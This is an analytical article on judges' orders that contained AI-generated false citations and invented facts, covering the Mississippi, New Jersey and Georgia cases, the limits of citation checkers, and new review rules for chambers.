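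Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, criticised Wingate for using false sources, misreading the law, and hiding the first order from the public.

Smith wrote of "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". The fabrications that Robinson and Arrington describe were in the two July versions, but the court vacated the August injunction. One judge raised the link between them at the hearing, asking whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Nobody can test this by having Wingate make the same decision again without the false material.

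Wingate maintains in his letter that the mistakes did not affect the "core legal reasoning". That is hard to accept for the first order. Whether a law is too vague depends on its wording, and the order attributed invented phrases to the law. Whether the law will do irreparable harm, which Wingate also found in August, depends on evidence, and the order cited invented declarations as evidence. He may have relied on the real statute and real witnesses by August, but the earlier orders gave the appeals court little reason to trust him on this.

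The second criticism has less to do with AI. Robinson reports that the majority found misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, and Arrington quotes Smith's charge that the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law. Trial judges also misread precedents without using AI, and appeal courts routinely correct them. The opinion devotes ten pages to how the next judge should read House Bill 1193 and what law applies. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined all of it, but the third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the last paragraph. All three judges therefore agreed to vacate the injunction and replace Wingate, but only two signed the criticisms.

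Smith's third complaint was that Wingate had taken the original order out of public view. The appeals court could read it only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and Smith called the judges "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that it had. Wingate explained in his letter that he feared people, including litigants without lawyers, would cite a flawed order. He added that the docket recorded the replacement and that the clerk's office kept a copy of the original. His fear was reasonable, but marking the order as superseded, as the state had proposed, would have addressed it without hiding the errors. Readers also cannot learn from a docket note recording the replacement what was wrong with the first order.

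### Which errors software could have caught

| Error | What would expose it | Would an ordinary citation checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Fourth Circuit case that does not exist | A search for the case | Yes |
| Four phrases that are not in the statute | A text search of the statute | Only if it also covers statutes |
| 11 false plaintiffs, two officials not sued in those roles | The complaint | No |
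| Declarations from four unknown people | The evidence on file | No |
| Programmes that three institutions had supposedly cancelled | The evidence on file | No |
| Misread Supreme Court decisions | Legal judgment | Sometimes, if the misreading is blatant |

*Cousins* was the easiest to catch. CourtListener's free lookup tool shows which case a citation belongs to. A failed search would have alerted a clerk to check the citation further, although it does not prove that a case is invented.

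Most of the other errors fall outside what researchers have tested. All five types of error in Liu and colleagues' classification concern citations to cases, while the Mississippi order was mostly wrong about the parties, the evidence and the statute. The conditions for a good legal citation apply here too, because a declaration cited by a judge must also exist and support the finding. The court had what it needed to check this. A simple program could have compared the names in the draft with those on the docket, which the clerk had asked Perplexity to summarise, and reported that 11 plaintiffs were missing.

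The misread precedents are different because a judge can quote a real decision accurately and still take too broad or too narrow a rule from it. Software might flag an order that plainly states the opposite of a holding, but a court has to decide disputes about how far a holding reaches.

### A New Jersey opinion and a Georgia divorce

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, of the federal trial court in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a class action by investors who accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to him on 22 July, the same day that Mississippi's lawyers filed their motion. According to Grassley (2025), CorMedix's lawyers complained that Neals had attributed statements to the defendants that they never made, quoted passages that were not in the decisions he cited, and misstated how some of those cases had ended. *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated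 Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* (Today's General Counsel) adds that he had cited a New York federal case that nobody could find.

Neals withdrew the opinion. Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that this opinion, too, was an early draft that had reached the docket without review. His chambers already banned such use, but the policy was unwritten.

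Software could have caught more of these errors than of those in Wingate's order. A lookup would have flagged the missing New York case, and a text search would have flagged the false quotations from decisions. Language models are fairly good at spotting a misstated outcome if they have the full text of the decision. Only the statements attributed to the defendants would have had to be checked against the case record.

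Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August, in which he again refused to dismiss the case. Perhaps sound authorities had always supported the result and the false ones were unnecessary. Or Neals may have decided first and then looked for better authorities, much as Hutcheson described doing. We can't tell which from the text, but CorMedix at least now had real sources to argue about. Neals also disclosed in a footnote that the court had issued a preliminary draft by mistake.

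In the Georgia case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, the false citations came from a lawyer. Sufyan Esaam had divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022 after serving notice by publication instead of having the papers delivered to her. She asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited two non-existent cases in reply, and both appeared in the trial judge's order refusing Shahid's request. Lynch had apparently drafted that order. American judges often have the winning side draft an order, and a judge who signs such a draft without checking it takes the same risk as one who signs a draft written by AI.

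Shahid pointed out the invented cases on appeal. Lynch's brief ignored the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant to the claims they were meant to support. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees that Georgia law does not allow. On 30 June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. It made no finding about who or what had put the invented cases into the order.

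Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins, who wrote the judgment, held that the two invented cases rebutted that presumption and prevented meaningful review, much as the unanswered argument in *Ruiz Torija* made it impossible to tell why the tenant had lost. The court therefore set aside the order without deciding whether Esaam's search for his wife was adequate.

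Watkins was less convincing on how the citations arose. In a footnote, Watkins called the 73% share of bogus citations in the brief consistent with the use of a general-purpose chatbot, because such models had hallucinated at least 75% of the time when researchers asked them about a court's core ruling. The similarity between the figures proves very little, because 73% is a share of citations and 75% is a rate of wrong answers.

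### When nobody contests an order

In all three cases the losing side found errors because it had a reason to look, whereas a winning party has little incentive to check an order it likes. The loser also needs money or help. Mississippi had government lawyers and CorMedix had a large law firm, while Shahid needed the appeal court's permission to be heard. Even motivated opponents can miss errors or find them too late. Lynch had cited the two invented cases in a filing before the trial judge ruled, and they still got into the order. *Cousins* remained in the order even after the correction that followed the state's motion.

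An uncontested order binds the parties even if its sources are false, and it becomes much harder to undo after the deadline for an appeal. Orders are most likely to go uncontested when one side has no lawyer or never appears. Nobody with a motive to find fault then reads the order, so an invented precedent may stay in it permanently. Charlotin's database cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because it includes only cases in which someone noticed the problem.

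An uncorrected order can also mislead other courts. Investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited Neals's original opinion to their own judge as additional authority. A citation checker would probably have passed it, because it was a real federal court decision. But the opinion itself relied on false sources, much as the *Reynolds* case that Lexis+ AI cited relied on the overruled *Casey* standard.

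Finding out how the errors arose is harder than finding the errors. Christina Frohock, a law professor quoted in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, said that nobody could compel the two federal judges to explain themselves and that they were unlikely to face discipline if they didn't. Another professor, Bruce Green, said in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* that judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of errors as lawyers. Both may be right, since Green was describing what the ethics rules permit and Frohock what was likely to happen. Wingate and Neals gave explanations only after a senator's letters prompted them to, and the Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's own account.

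Lawyers face more direct penalties. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief that AI had largely written and the lawyer had not verified. Smith was on that panel too, and Chief Judge Elrod wrote the opinion, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. In the Mississippi case, the plaintiffs suffered most. They lost their injunction because of errors in the judge's chambers, and now have to persuade a new judge or ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

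### Rules for judges' chambers

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after Wingate's corrected order. It advises them not to delegate core judicial functions such as deciding cases, to verify everything an AI tool produces, and to take extreme care with novel legal questions. It also asks them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but does not require disclosure. The office describes the guidance as temporary suggestions while it develops more permanent policy.

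Wingate and Neals also changed their own procedures. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk must now review every draft independently, and staff attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case to the final draft. Neals put his ban on generative AI into writing and strengthened his review process.

The printouts are a good safeguard, because nobody can print a case that does not exist, and the judge can compare the text with the draft. They would have exposed *Cousins* but not the false plaintiffs or declarations, so the second clerk would still have to check the draft against the record. Neals's written ban looks weaker, since his intern had already broken both the spoken ban and the law school's policy. Neals also concedes that ordinary research tools now have AI built in, which makes it hard to say what the ban covers.

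Both judges already had a review process, but both faulty drafts reached the docket without going through it. A stricter review does not prevent that unless staff are also unable to file unreviewed drafts. The clerk's office could, for example, refuse any opinion without a signed checklist of its cases, quotations and references to the record.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* records that Grassley wanted formal rules on AI use for every federal court. He had also asked both judges to restore their original orders to the docket, but Wingate declined. When the Fifth Circuit ruled a year later, Robinson still listed formal rules for judges' chambers as a development to watch for.
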